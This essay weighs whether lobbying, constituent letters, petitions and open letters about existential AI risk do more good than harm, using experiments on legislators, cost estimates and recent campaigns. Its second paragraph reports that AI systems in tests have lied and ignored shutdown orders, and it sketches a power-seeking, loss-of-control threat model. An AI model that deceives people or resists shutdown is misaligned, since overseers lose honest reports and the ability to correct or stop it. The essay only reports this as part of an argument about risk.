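# Does lobbying and petitioning about advanced AI risk do more good than harm?

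## What people ask governments to do about AI risk, and what is in dispute

Since about 2023, people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe have been signing petitions, writing to their representatives and meeting lawmakers to ask governments to prevent one. They are concerned about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They mostly expect it to come from superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some people who share the fear think the campaigning could make the catastrophe more likely, for instance by persuading governments that the technology is too powerful to let a rival have it first.

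The argument that people could lose control of AI starts with how companies make it. Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Nobody can read off the goals it ends up with, and these may conflict with what people want once the system meets situations unlike its training. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), whose author had pressed Congress for AI laws at the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, adds that power helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals could all come to seek it. In tests, AI systems have already lied and ignored orders to shut down, at least occasionally. If systems like that could also outcompete people, humanity might lose control for good.

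Others doubt this, or doubt that it is close. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article hostile to the AI company Anthropic, quotes former White House AI czar David Sacks, who in May 2025 called loss of control a legitimate worry but one "hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for". A reader who commented on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* was calm for a different reason, arguing that companies would adopt a technical fix if researchers found an affordable one, because unsafe products sell badly and shareholders gain nothing if they die. That argument depends mostly on finding such a fix, which nobody has done yet.

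### Ways of asking

A petition is a request to an authority, and its weight depends on how many people sign it rather than how famous they are. In September 2026, a user called Courtney started *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* on Resistbot, a service for messaging US officials. It urges senators to co-sponsor a bill against superintelligence. It had 645 signers and was seeking 1,000.

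An open letter is a published statement that gains its weight mainly from who signs it. Seventy signatures would make a poor petition, but Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, described a letter in which more than 70 British MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked the prime minister to back a ban. (Resistbot labels Courtney's text an open letter too. Going by where its weight comes from, it is a petition.)

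A constituent message is a letter, email or call from a voter to their own representative, and it carries weight because the sender can vote. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, provides a template in *Write to your representative*. The sender adds a name and constituency, mentions that leading scientists and company heads have warned of extinction, and urges the representative to call publicly for new laws. A busy office probably looks at the constituency first, to check whether the sender can vote for the representative.

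Lobbying is direct contact with lawmakers or officials to influence a decision, by professionals or volunteers. Its strength is access, because officials can ask questions and visitors can answer them. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most capable AI systems, explains in its *US Lobbying Guide* that any US citizen can seek meetings with at least three congressional offices, those of one representative and two senators. A meeting lasts about half an hour, usually with staff, and should include "the ask", the specific thing a campaign wants a lawmaker to do. In the guide's example, the ask is to co-sponsor a bill that requires outside evaluations of powerful AI systems.

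Volunteers who follow the guide bring votes as well as arguments, while other advocates bring only arguments. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, describes some 50 to 70 meetings that Akash had with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. He could have been a constituent of very few of those offices.

### From disclosure to a ban

The asks run from mild to drastic. What changes along the way is who decides whether a company may go ahead.

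Transparency duties leave that decision with the company but require it to tell others what it is doing or what went wrong. The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents, but some can still go unreported. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident of May 2026 involving RubyGems, perhaps in part because the law is unclear about what companies must report. More fundamentally, a duty to report a risk does not stop a company from releasing the model. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* points out that under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, a company could have reported that its model seemed risky and then released it anyway.

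In an audit, an outsider checks the developer's work. That author's own proposal is modest. Before deploying a billion-dollar model, a developer should have to consult at least one other party, which could be an insurer, an auditor, a regulator, or even the company's own lawyer. Whether an audit can stop anything depends on what the law requires after a bad result.

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it can act. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, proposed licences for large clusters of computers and for developing frontier models, the most capable of their time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed something close to this in November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he called for independent safety tests and a government power to block models that fail them. He also suggested making companies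 wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

A pause would halt development of the most capable AI systems for a time or until conditions are met, while a ban on superintelligence would have no end date. One American bill would do both. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train or modify systems above a threshold of computing power until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, and superintelligence would remain illegal after that. The bill's definition of superintelligence also includes any AI that can act to destroy or disempower humanity, even if it does not exceed human intelligence in all areas. Two people who say they support a ban may therefore support different things.

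People who want a slowdown and people who want a stop can disagree with each other as sharply as anyone disagrees with the industry. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Amodei's general call for a slower pace to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. When Anthropic then committed to waiting only 14 days before using a new model for AI research, he changed the 50 to 85.

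### Three separate questions

People arguing about whether to sign a petition or write to the government often fail to separate three questions: whether a policy is good, whether a campaign for it makes it more likely to pass, and whether one more person's act helps. Someone may favour licensing and think that a loud campaign for a ban makes licensing harder to pass. Someone else may think Courtney's petition is right and useful, but doubt that signature number 646 makes any difference. A voter who dislikes the idea of a ban can still write to ask for audits.

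*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* lists the reasons people give for waiting: nobody is sure which policies would help, safety advocates have not learned how to lobby, and the movement has too few senior politicians. The first reason concerns whether the policies are good, and the other two concern the campaign for them. The author is very confident about both the policies and the campaign. His case for the policies is stronger, because it is hard to see how a second opinion before a dangerous release makes things worse. The same argument does not apply to the campaign, because lawmakers can reject a sensible rule because of who is asking for it, or pass a bad version.

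Judging a campaign or a single letter requires estimating its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so estimates have to use probabilities.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a law requiring audits would cut existential risk by one percentage point, and that a campaign raises its chance of passing from 20% to 25%. Even if the law passes, the campaign deserves credit for only those five points of probability, so in expectation it lowers existential risk by 0.05 of a percentage point. Now suppose the campaign also has a 2% chance of frightening the government into a crash programme to build superintelligence first, and that such a programme would add four points to the risk. This raises the expected risk by 0.08 of a point, so the campaign does net harm even though it makes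 a good law more likely: after all its effects are counted, existential risk is higher than it would otherwise have been. If the chance of a crash programme is only 1%, the expected increase falls to 0.04 of a point and the campaign reduces risk overall.

So neither a bad side effect nor a victory is enough to show whether lobbying did more harm than good. Its effects also have to be compared with a world in which worried citizens stay out of politics but supporters of the AI industry still spend money on it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (US political committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates) that launched with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

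### Who is on which side

PauseAI and ControlAI think the drastic policies are right and that public pressure brings them closer. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause is already popular with Americans and that his group's job is to turn that popularity into action. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, ControlAI puts much of its effort into lobbying parliamentarians, and more than a hundred have publicly backed AI safety measures after it approached them.

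The most important critics here accept the danger but distrust the campaigns. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer on AI policy, expects a mass movement to confuse the debate with misguided proposals and to link sober organisations with protesters whom officials regard as cranks. Amodei partly shares this view. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complained that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they made a backlash inevitable by calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Readers may discount his view because he sells the product that a pause would stop, but Leicht's similar worry doesn't depend on Amodei's motives.

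Opponents of regulation object to the policies themselves. Sacks compares approval before release to queueing at a motor-vehicle office. In remarks reproduced by Freedom Bunker, he predicts that China would win and that the rules would serve the big companies that helped write them. The Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before new models are released, but has kept some national security measures. Much of this opposition concerns growth and competitiveness rather than the existential risk that worries campaigners. It bears on that risk mainly through China, because a law meant to make AI safer could increase the danger if slowing American companies gave the lead to less careful developers.

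### Why the lobbying started late

For a long time, most people worried about advanced AI hardly considered politics. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) collected the reasons she had heard from people around her. They thought a slowdown would affect only the United States and the most careful companies, so reckless developers would build advanced AI first. They also thought that worldwide coordination was hopeless and that regulators knew too little to write good rules. Safety researchers had friends in the AI companies, and agitating against them felt like a betrayal. The researchers valued these friendships both for themselves and as a way to get the companies to take safety seriously. Grace also suspected motives that people would be less willing to admit, including the hope that AI would arrive in time to save the present generation from death. She noted something close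 to a taboo on discussing a slowdown.

Grace replied that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. She pointed to nuclear energy, human cloning, and the American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed half a million people a year worldwide. These examples show that restraint is possible, but they are weaker evidence that campaigners can bring it about deliberately, and the vaccine case reflects poorly on regulators. Grace claimed only that the first guess about whether to try to slow AI should be "probably", and that people should think before dismissing the idea.

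Another obstacle was not knowing what to ask for. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, wrote in 2021 that it was hard to name policy goals that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. In April 2023 he wrote that "much has changed since then" and listed twelve policy goals that he tentatively favoured.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long worked on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, changed course most sharply. Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, wrote that MIRI thought researchers were very unlikely to solve the problem in time, and that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had made policymakers willing to discuss extinction. In 2023 MIRI therefore took up policy and public communication alongside research. These had become its top priority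 by the time of its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), and Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, gave the aim as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI made this change because it had lost faith in alignment research, without having found evidence that lobbying works, and it was hopeful about international agreements only "relatively speaking".

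Most of the political work that followed happened out of public view, through officials and think tanks. Transformer credits insiders with a part in Biden's executive order and in the testing and transparency rules of the EU's AI Act, but adds that President Trump rescinded the order and that the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. In 2025, *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* still counted three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and argued that this ratio was backwards. But one reader of Bourgon's update predicted that MIRI would win little political influence and would put people off the technical research that might have solved the problem. The reader called MIRI's change of strategy "probably a net negative".

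## What one letter to a representative can change

Messaging a representative is the easiest way for most people to ask for AI laws, and one of the few political acts that researchers have tested experimentally. Daniel Bergan, a political communication researcher at Michigan State University, ran two studies in which state legislators were randomly assigned to hear from constituents about a bill or not. In both, the legislators who heard from constituents were more likely to vote for the bill. Neither bill was about AI, though, and a few messages probably stand out more in a state legislature than in Congress.

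### Emails in New Hampshire and calls in Michigan

Campaigners tend to write to legislators they think they can persuade. If those legislators then vote as the campaigners wanted, it is hard to know whether the letters made any difference. Bergan avoided this problem by choosing the recipients at random.

Bergan's first experiment, published in 2009, took place during a real campaign for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020) describes how he randomly assigned 120 of the state's more than 400 legislators either to receive emails or to a control group. The coalition behind the campaign used software that directed its supporters' emails to the first group. Those legislators received only about three emails each, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, but Bergan estimated that the emails raised support on critical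 votes by 20 percentage points (MSUToday, *Ask the expert best practices to get legislator responses*).

If the 120 legislators were split into two groups of 60 and their votes were fairly evenly divided, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points in either direction, so an estimate of 20 points would be consistent with a true effect of 2 to 38 points. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because a small experiment reaches statistical significance only when its estimate happens to be large.

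The second experiment covered all 148 Michigan legislators. In 2011 a health coalition was campaigning for "Matt's Safe School Law", which would require every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole (*Call Your Legislator*, 2015) sorted the legislators by chamber, party, past votes on bullying and how Republican their districts were, so that the comparison groups would be alike. They then randomly assigned each legislator to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks.

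The callers were real constituents, but they had not planned to call anyone. A consulting firm phoned them and told them about Matt Epling, a student who killed himself after older pupils assaulted him. If they agreed to support the bill, the firm immediately connected them to their legislator's office.

Legislators assigned to get calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill on final passage. More calls did not increase the effect. If anything, 65 calls worked slightly less well than 22 or 33, though the study was too small to tell those groups apart. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that state legislators hear from so few people on most issues that a few calls are enough to influence their votes.

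The Michigan estimate is also rough. With 148 legislators and evenly split votes, the margin of error on a simple comparison would be at least 16 points, which is larger than the effect. The reported precision must come from a lopsided vote or from the researchers' adjustments for party, voting record and other differences. Such adjustments are standard practice, and the researchers report that using other measures of past behaviour did not change the result much. They also checked whether ten characteristics of legislators altered the effect. Only party seemed to, and that finding was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for running ten tests.

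Two related experiments make the basic finding more believable. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2024) reports that Yan (2020) found that a call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but found some evidence that constituents' calls did. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion, according to an abstract that John Sides reproduced in Washington Monthly.

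The New Mexico result suggests that letters might work because legislators often do not know what their voters think, and some adjust when they find out. But the poll results moved them towards whatever their voters wanted, which could be the opposite of what a campaigner wants. Letters about AI risk should therefore work best when the legislator can believe that many other voters agree with the writer.

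There was no sign in either of Bergan's experiments that messages pushed legislators away from a bill. This is only limited reassurance for anyone who fears that writing could backfire, because smoke-free workplaces and protecting children from bullies are easier causes to support than a ban on a technology that the government wants to lead in.

### Why Congress may be different

A New Hampshire legislator represents about 3,000 people, so three constituents who email are one in a thousand. A member of the US House of Representatives represents about 750,000. *Writing Your Representatives* cites an estimate that members of Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013 and perhaps 3,000 now, but reports finding no primary source for the newer number. At 3,000 contacts a week, three emails would be 0.1% of the total.

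A letter's effect also depends on its subject. Bergan expects smaller effects on issues that are better known and more divisive than bullying, which got little media coverage and on which the parties had not taken clear positions. There was also little other campaigning over the Michigan bill, apart from some direct lobbying by its supporters and opposition from at least one conservative Christian group. By contrast, campaigners for AI laws face the industry-friendly super PACs of Leading the Future. However, views on extinction risk do not yet follow party lines everywhere. The British parliamentarians who have backed ControlAI's campaign come from several parties, so a legislator there who acts on a letter would not necessarily be defying their own party.

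Another difference is that Bergan measured votes on bills, while ControlAI's template and Courtney's petition ask for a public statement and for co-sponsors. These are easier to give than a vote against one's party, so letters might produce them more often. They are also worth less, because a bill can gather co-sponsors for years and never reach a vote.

Offices may also care less about policy letters than about other mail. For *A field experiment on legislators home styles*, Butler, Karpowitz and Pope sent about 1,000 letters from real people to nearly 500 legislative offices. Both state and federal offices were more responsive to letters asking for help with a service than to letters about policy. The researchers think legislators do favours for constituents partly to gain more freedom over policy. A slow reply does not prove that a letter had no effect on a vote, but the result is still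 discouraging for people who write about policy.

### The price of a changed outcome

*Writing Your Representatives* uses Bergan's two experiments to estimate how many messages it takes to change the result of a vote. The formula multiplies three quantities: how much one message shifts a legislator's vote, the number of legislators, and the chance that a given shift in votes changes the outcome. Multiplying by the number of legislators makes sense only if each of them gets a message, so the calculation is easiest to follow for a full round of messages.

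In Michigan, 22 calls produced a shift of about 12 percentage points. If each call contributed equally, it added 0.55 of a point, so one call to each of the 148 legislators would add about 0.8 of a vote. The post's author used congressional records to estimate how many results would have flipped if a few more votes had changed. If one extra vote changes the outcome 1.1% of the time, a round of 148 calls has about a 0.9% chance of changing it. On average, it would take about 115 rounds, or 17,000 calls, to change one outcome.

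This matches the post's median estimate for Michigan because the 1.1% comes from working backwards from it. To be cautious, the author assumed smaller shifts than the experiments found, so in the full model one extra vote must decide the outcome somewhat more often than 1.1% of the time. Still, about one bill in a hundred is a believable rate.

For Congress, the author scaled the number up by population, then doubled it because Congress attracts more attention and probably more mail per person. The United States has about 34 times as many people as Michigan, so these steps give 17,000 × 34 × 2, or about 1.2 million, but the post gives 2.2 million. The figure for California is also nearly twice what the state's population would suggest. Both figures would fit if the author had scaled from a state of five or six million people instead of Michigan's ten million, but that is a guess. Either way,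 a factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

| Where | Messages per changed outcome: median (90% interval) | Cost: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan legislature | 17,000 (6,200 to 130,000) | $440,000 ($31,000 to $3.8 million) |
| California legislature | not given | $3.1 million ($220,000 to $27 million) |
| US Congress | 2.2 million (810,000 to 17 million) | $58 million ($4 million to $500 million) |

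Most of the cost is the estimated value of volunteers' time, about $26 a message, rather than money anyone pays. The author assumed that each volunteer writes a personal letter and earns more than the average person, as many readers of the post do. The cost would be lower if volunteers earned less or sent a ready-made letter.

The post also gives mean costs, which are much lower, at $130,000 for Michigan and $17 million for Congress. The author calculated them by averaging how much change each dollar buys and then inverting the result, which gives more weight to the possibility that letters work very well. This is the right average for someone who wants to do the most good in expectation, but the author was uneasy that being less certain about letters could make them look like a better deal.

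On the median estimate, one letter to Congress has about a 1 in 2.2 million chance of changing an outcome. The author thinks $58 million would probably be a good price for a federal version of recent state laws on frontier AI, although how much a changed vote would lower existential risk is a separate question. Such a law may also take more than one changed vote, because a bill has to pass both chambers and normally needs the president's signature. A letter asking for a bad law would have the same tiny chance of changing an outcome, and so of doing harm.

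### What one more message adds

The model's most important assumption is that each message contributes a small and equal share of the effect. Neither experiment tested this, and Michigan's result counts against it, since 65 calls had no more effect than 22. Dividing the 12 points by 22 calls gives 0.55 of a point per call, but dividing by 65 gives less than 0.2. In New Hampshire, 20 points from three emails comes to nearly 7 points per email, more than 35 times the lower Michigan figure.

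Moving from a state to Congress makes this problem worse. Michigan has about seven times as many people as New Hampshire, and its legislators received about seven times as many messages. That seems to support scaling the number of messages by population, but Bergan and Cole chose the number of calls in advance. Nobody knows whether three calls would have been enough in Michigan. If they would have been, the number of messages needed may hardly depend on population.

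The post's estimate for Congress requires only a small effect on each member. Using its mean estimate of 1.9 million messages per changed outcome, 19,000 messages would have about a 1% chance of changing one. That is about 36 messages for each of the 535 members. On the rough numbers used for Michigan above, those 36 messages would need to make a member a little over half a percentage point more likely to vote the right way. Bergan and Cole found a shift about twenty times as large from 22 calls. The model therefore already assumes that Congress is much harder to influence, but nobody has tested whether 36 messages have even that small effect on a member who gets thousands every week.

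If the first few messages matter most, the average is a poor guide for any particular writer. A letter to a state legislator about an AI bill that nobody else has mentioned could have many times the effect the model estimates, while one more letter to a senator about a famous bill could have almost none. A letter would probably have the most effect before a close vote on a bill that few people are writing about, and state legislatures have more of these votes.

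### Personal letters, form letters and what staff say

Congressional staff say they take constituents seriously. In a 2011 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, which *Writing Your Representatives* summarises, senior staff ranked in-person visits above personal messages, followed by lobbyists and then form letters. Most still gave form letters "some influence". Whether a message came by post, email or phone made little difference, though phone calls did slightly worse.

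Staff have an obvious reason to give these answers, since few people who work for an elected politician want to say that voters matter less than lobbyists. Lobbyists told the post's author that lawmakers listen to them more than to constituents, but they also have a reason to say so, because they sell that influence.

Better evidence comes from comparing what staff say with what they know and do. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed 101 senior congressional staff in 2016. About 80% said constituents' opinions were very or extremely important when advising their bosses. Yet staff often misjudged those opinions on five issues, including gun control and the minimum wage, and tended to think their constituents more conservative than they were. In an experiment within the survey, staff judged letters from businesses to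 be more representative of local opinion than letters from ordinary constituents. About 45% also indicated, through a technique that lets people admit embarrassing things indirectly, that they had changed their minds about legislation after a group gave their boss a campaign contribution.

Only 9.6% of the staff contacted took part, so the exact percentages may be off. The results still leave some hope for letter writers, because staff who want to know what voters think, but have a poor idea of it, might learn something from a letter. They might also decide that the writer is unusual and ignore the letter.

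Lawmakers seem to discount people they disagree with. In two surveys described in MSUToday, Butler and Adam Dynes asked state and local policymakers to judge an imaginary constituent who had written about a controversial policy. The policymakers rated the writer as less knowledgeable when the letter went against their own view. Bergan and two colleagues later tested a remedy with local officials, using emails about the minimum wage. Some emails said the writer had read a lot about the subject, while others summarised and cited a study. Citing a study did more to convince officials that the writer understood the issue, and it had no measurable downside. That doesn't show that a citation changes votes, but adding one takes only a sentence or two. Someone writing to a lawmaker who doubts that AI is dangerous could add a finding from a safety test to ControlAI's template.

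It is less clear whether to go further and write the whole letter oneself. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that a form letter takes about two minutes, a tenth of the time a personal letter takes. A personal letter is therefore the better use of time only if it has more than ten times the effect. No experiment has compared how the two affect legislators' votes. The author recommends a personal letter to anyone who has time to write one, but thinks the New Hampshire emails, which had the largest measured effect, were probably mostly form letters.

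Staff have good reason to value effort. When letters took time to write, a full mailbag showed that many people cared about an issue. Software now lets a campaign produce thousands of letters at little cost, and phone calls are not much better evidence of strong feeling. The Washington Examiner's *Off the Hook* describes callers for the Center for Individual Freedom, a free-market group, who phoned people and offered to connect them to Representative Hudson's office to ask for a law protecting consumers online. Telecom companies were pushing for such a bill at the time, but none emerged. Much the same method worked in Michigan, but a congressional office that gets many such calls has more reason to wonder who arranged them.

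### Emails about AI, and the Big Ask

For AI risk itself, the best available figure comes from Britain, where lgonza and a co-author examined ControlAI's campaign to get parliamentarians to sign a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 people, and the quarter or so who are in the UK have sent over 10,000 emails. These emails alone led an estimated 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. By May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, so the emails account for at most 8% of them. Most of the rest signed after meeting ControlAI's staff.

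This estimate is not independent. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which works with ControlAI. They got their data from ControlAI and let it comment on a draft. They disclose all of this. The estimate also lacks a control group. A parliamentarian who signed after getting emails might have signed anyway, and one who signed after a meeting might have agreed to meet because of the emails. The true number could therefore be higher or lower than 5 to 10.

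Even so, it is a reason to expect less than the American experiments suggest. If all 10,000 emails went to the 650 members of the House of Commons, each member received about 15 on average. An effect as large as Michigan's would have produced nearly 80 new supporters, but ControlAI's emails seem to have produced around a tenth of that. Signing a statement about extinction is a bigger step than voting against bullying, and the emails were probably not spread evenly. But the gap fits Bergan's warning that messages would have less effect on more contentious issues.

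Letter-writing on a much larger scale preceded Britain's Climate Change Act. The environmental group Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask campaign with the musician Thom Yorke in May 2005 to demand a law with binding climate targets. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, or about 300 per MP, and a majority of MPs (412) signed a parliamentary motion in support. The government announced a climate bill about 18 months after the launch, and in November 2008 the Act became the first binding national climate law in any country.

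It is hard to say how much of this the letters achieved. Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff and a coalition of more than 100 organisations behind it, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was real. MPs also risked little by signing the motion. ControlAI began with a danger that few politicians had heard of, and its supporters have sent about a twentieth as many messages. Their 10,000 emails do not show that letters about AI would fail at the scale of the Big Ask. But lgonza and the co-author chose well-known and relatively successful campaigns for comparison, which leaves out letter-writing drives that failed and were forgotten. Even among these campaigns, support did not always lead to a law. Zero Hour, which also relies on pressure from constituents, has won the backing of 246 parliamentarians for its Climate and Nature Bill since 2020, but lgonza and the co-author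 list no Act among its results.

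## What open letters and mass petitions achieve

Researchers can't test an open letter the way Bergan tested constituent messages, because everyone can read it at once, which leaves no comparison group. Most evidence about open letters and petitions therefore comes from looking at what happened afterwards and considering what else could have caused it.

### How a signature can matter

Signatures can show officials that experts or large numbers of voters are worried. How much a signature should change an official's mind depends on who signed and what they risked by signing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an engineer at an AI company has a 10% chance of signing a warning if the company's work is dangerous and a 2% chance if it is safe. Her signature should then multiply the official's odds that the work is dangerous by five. If her employer endorses the warning, signing becomes easy either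 way, and the chances might be 20% and 10%, so her signature should only double the odds. A thousand signatures are also much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgments, because the signers read the same news and talk to each other.

Signatures can also show signers how many others agree with them. Someone who thinks she is the only worried person in her department may keep quiet, and her colleagues may be keeping quiet for the same reason. A public list solves this because everyone on it can see the others and knows the others can see them. The text can be vague for this purpose, as long as hesitant people recognise the names.

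Finally, signatures can help a lawmaker defend taking up a strange-sounding cause, because she can point to respectable people who asked her to. That works only if her critics respect some of the signatories, and if the signatories clearly asked for what she is proposing.

These conditions are hard to meet together, because a precise demand that requires signers to give something up will put people off. Nor do large numbers of signatures make up for signers who lack influence or a poor route to the decision-maker. Einstein's signature got a letter about the atomic bomb to President Roosevelt in 1939, while Leo Szilard's 1945 petition against using the bomb, signed by about 70 scientists, seems never to have reached President Truman.

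### Two warnings in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, released an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signers called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) stressed that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market.

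More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including leading AI researchers and Elon Musk, but no leading company paused. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later, which suggests that signing had committed him to little. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) credited it in *The Pause Letter* with sparking a global debate about a pause. He was judging his own institute's work, and the release of ChatGPT four months before the letter had already started a wider debate about AI. Still, the letter plausibly turned some of that debate towards stopping.

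Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, took nearly the opposite approach. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and puts that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. It calls for no specific action. The organisers wanted to make the subject easier to discuss and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts were worried.

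DailyAI (2023) counted 350 signers of the AI extinction statement at its release, about a hundredth of the pause letter's eventual total. But they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement's organisers verified signers by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The pause letter's organisers collected names through a web form and ask anyone listed in error to write in.

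A company head who warns that his industry could cause human extinction seems to be hurting his own business, so officials have some reason to listen. But the heads who signed gave up nothing, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy. An official could reasonably take Hinton's signature more seriously than theirs, since he had just left Google and had no product to sell.

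The statement did reach people in power. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in full in her annual speech to the European Parliament. That is about as clear as evidence of an open letter's reach can be. She introduced it as a warning from hundreds of experts, so it seems to have given her political cover. It is much harder to credit the statement with any law, because the Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act two years earlier, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already testified to Congress about AI before the statement came out.

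### A broad coalition for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence. This called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". More than 700 public figures had signed at launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Future of Life Institute reported over 15,000 signatures by the end of the first day, and its website showed about 134,000 in August 2026. (In a forum post, plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, wondered whether the total includes signatures from a partner site that checks them less carefully.)

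The organisers seem to have chosen early signers who would give lawmakers political cover. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Almost any lawmaker could find someone on the list whom their own voters trust.

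What the signatories want is less clear than it looks. Stuart Russell, one of the best-known researchers to sign, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. A lawmaker who cites his signature as support for a ban might find that he disagrees.

The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported fast development without regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, inferred from the 5% that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because the other 95% includes people who were undecided or wanted light regulation. The 64% is a better number for campaigners to use. It is also a better measure of public opinion than the 134,000 signatures, because the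 signers selected themselves.

Eleven months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the American bill that would combine a pause with a ban. The statement may have helped make the idea familiar, but the bill also followed a summer of alarming news about AI. The bill's prohibition also has no end date, whereas the statement's ends when scientists and the public are satisfied. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports emerging bipartisan support for such bans, though the backers the law firm names are all Democrats except Sanders, an independent. Bannon's signature does not yet seem to have persuaded many Republicans in Congress.

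### The 2026 letter and the break-in

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing down automated AI development, in which AI systems do AI research. They wanted to make a later slowdown possible and did not ask for one now. The letter had 1,224 signers soon after release, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026). The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

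In a tally that thezvi reproduces, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's and DeepMind's. These shares are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was conspicuously absent.

These people know more about what the companies are building than almost anyone, so their signatures are informative. But many of them risked little by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An OpenAI engineer who signed was publicly agreeing with her employer, so her signature is weaker evidence than one from an engineer whose company had stayed silent.

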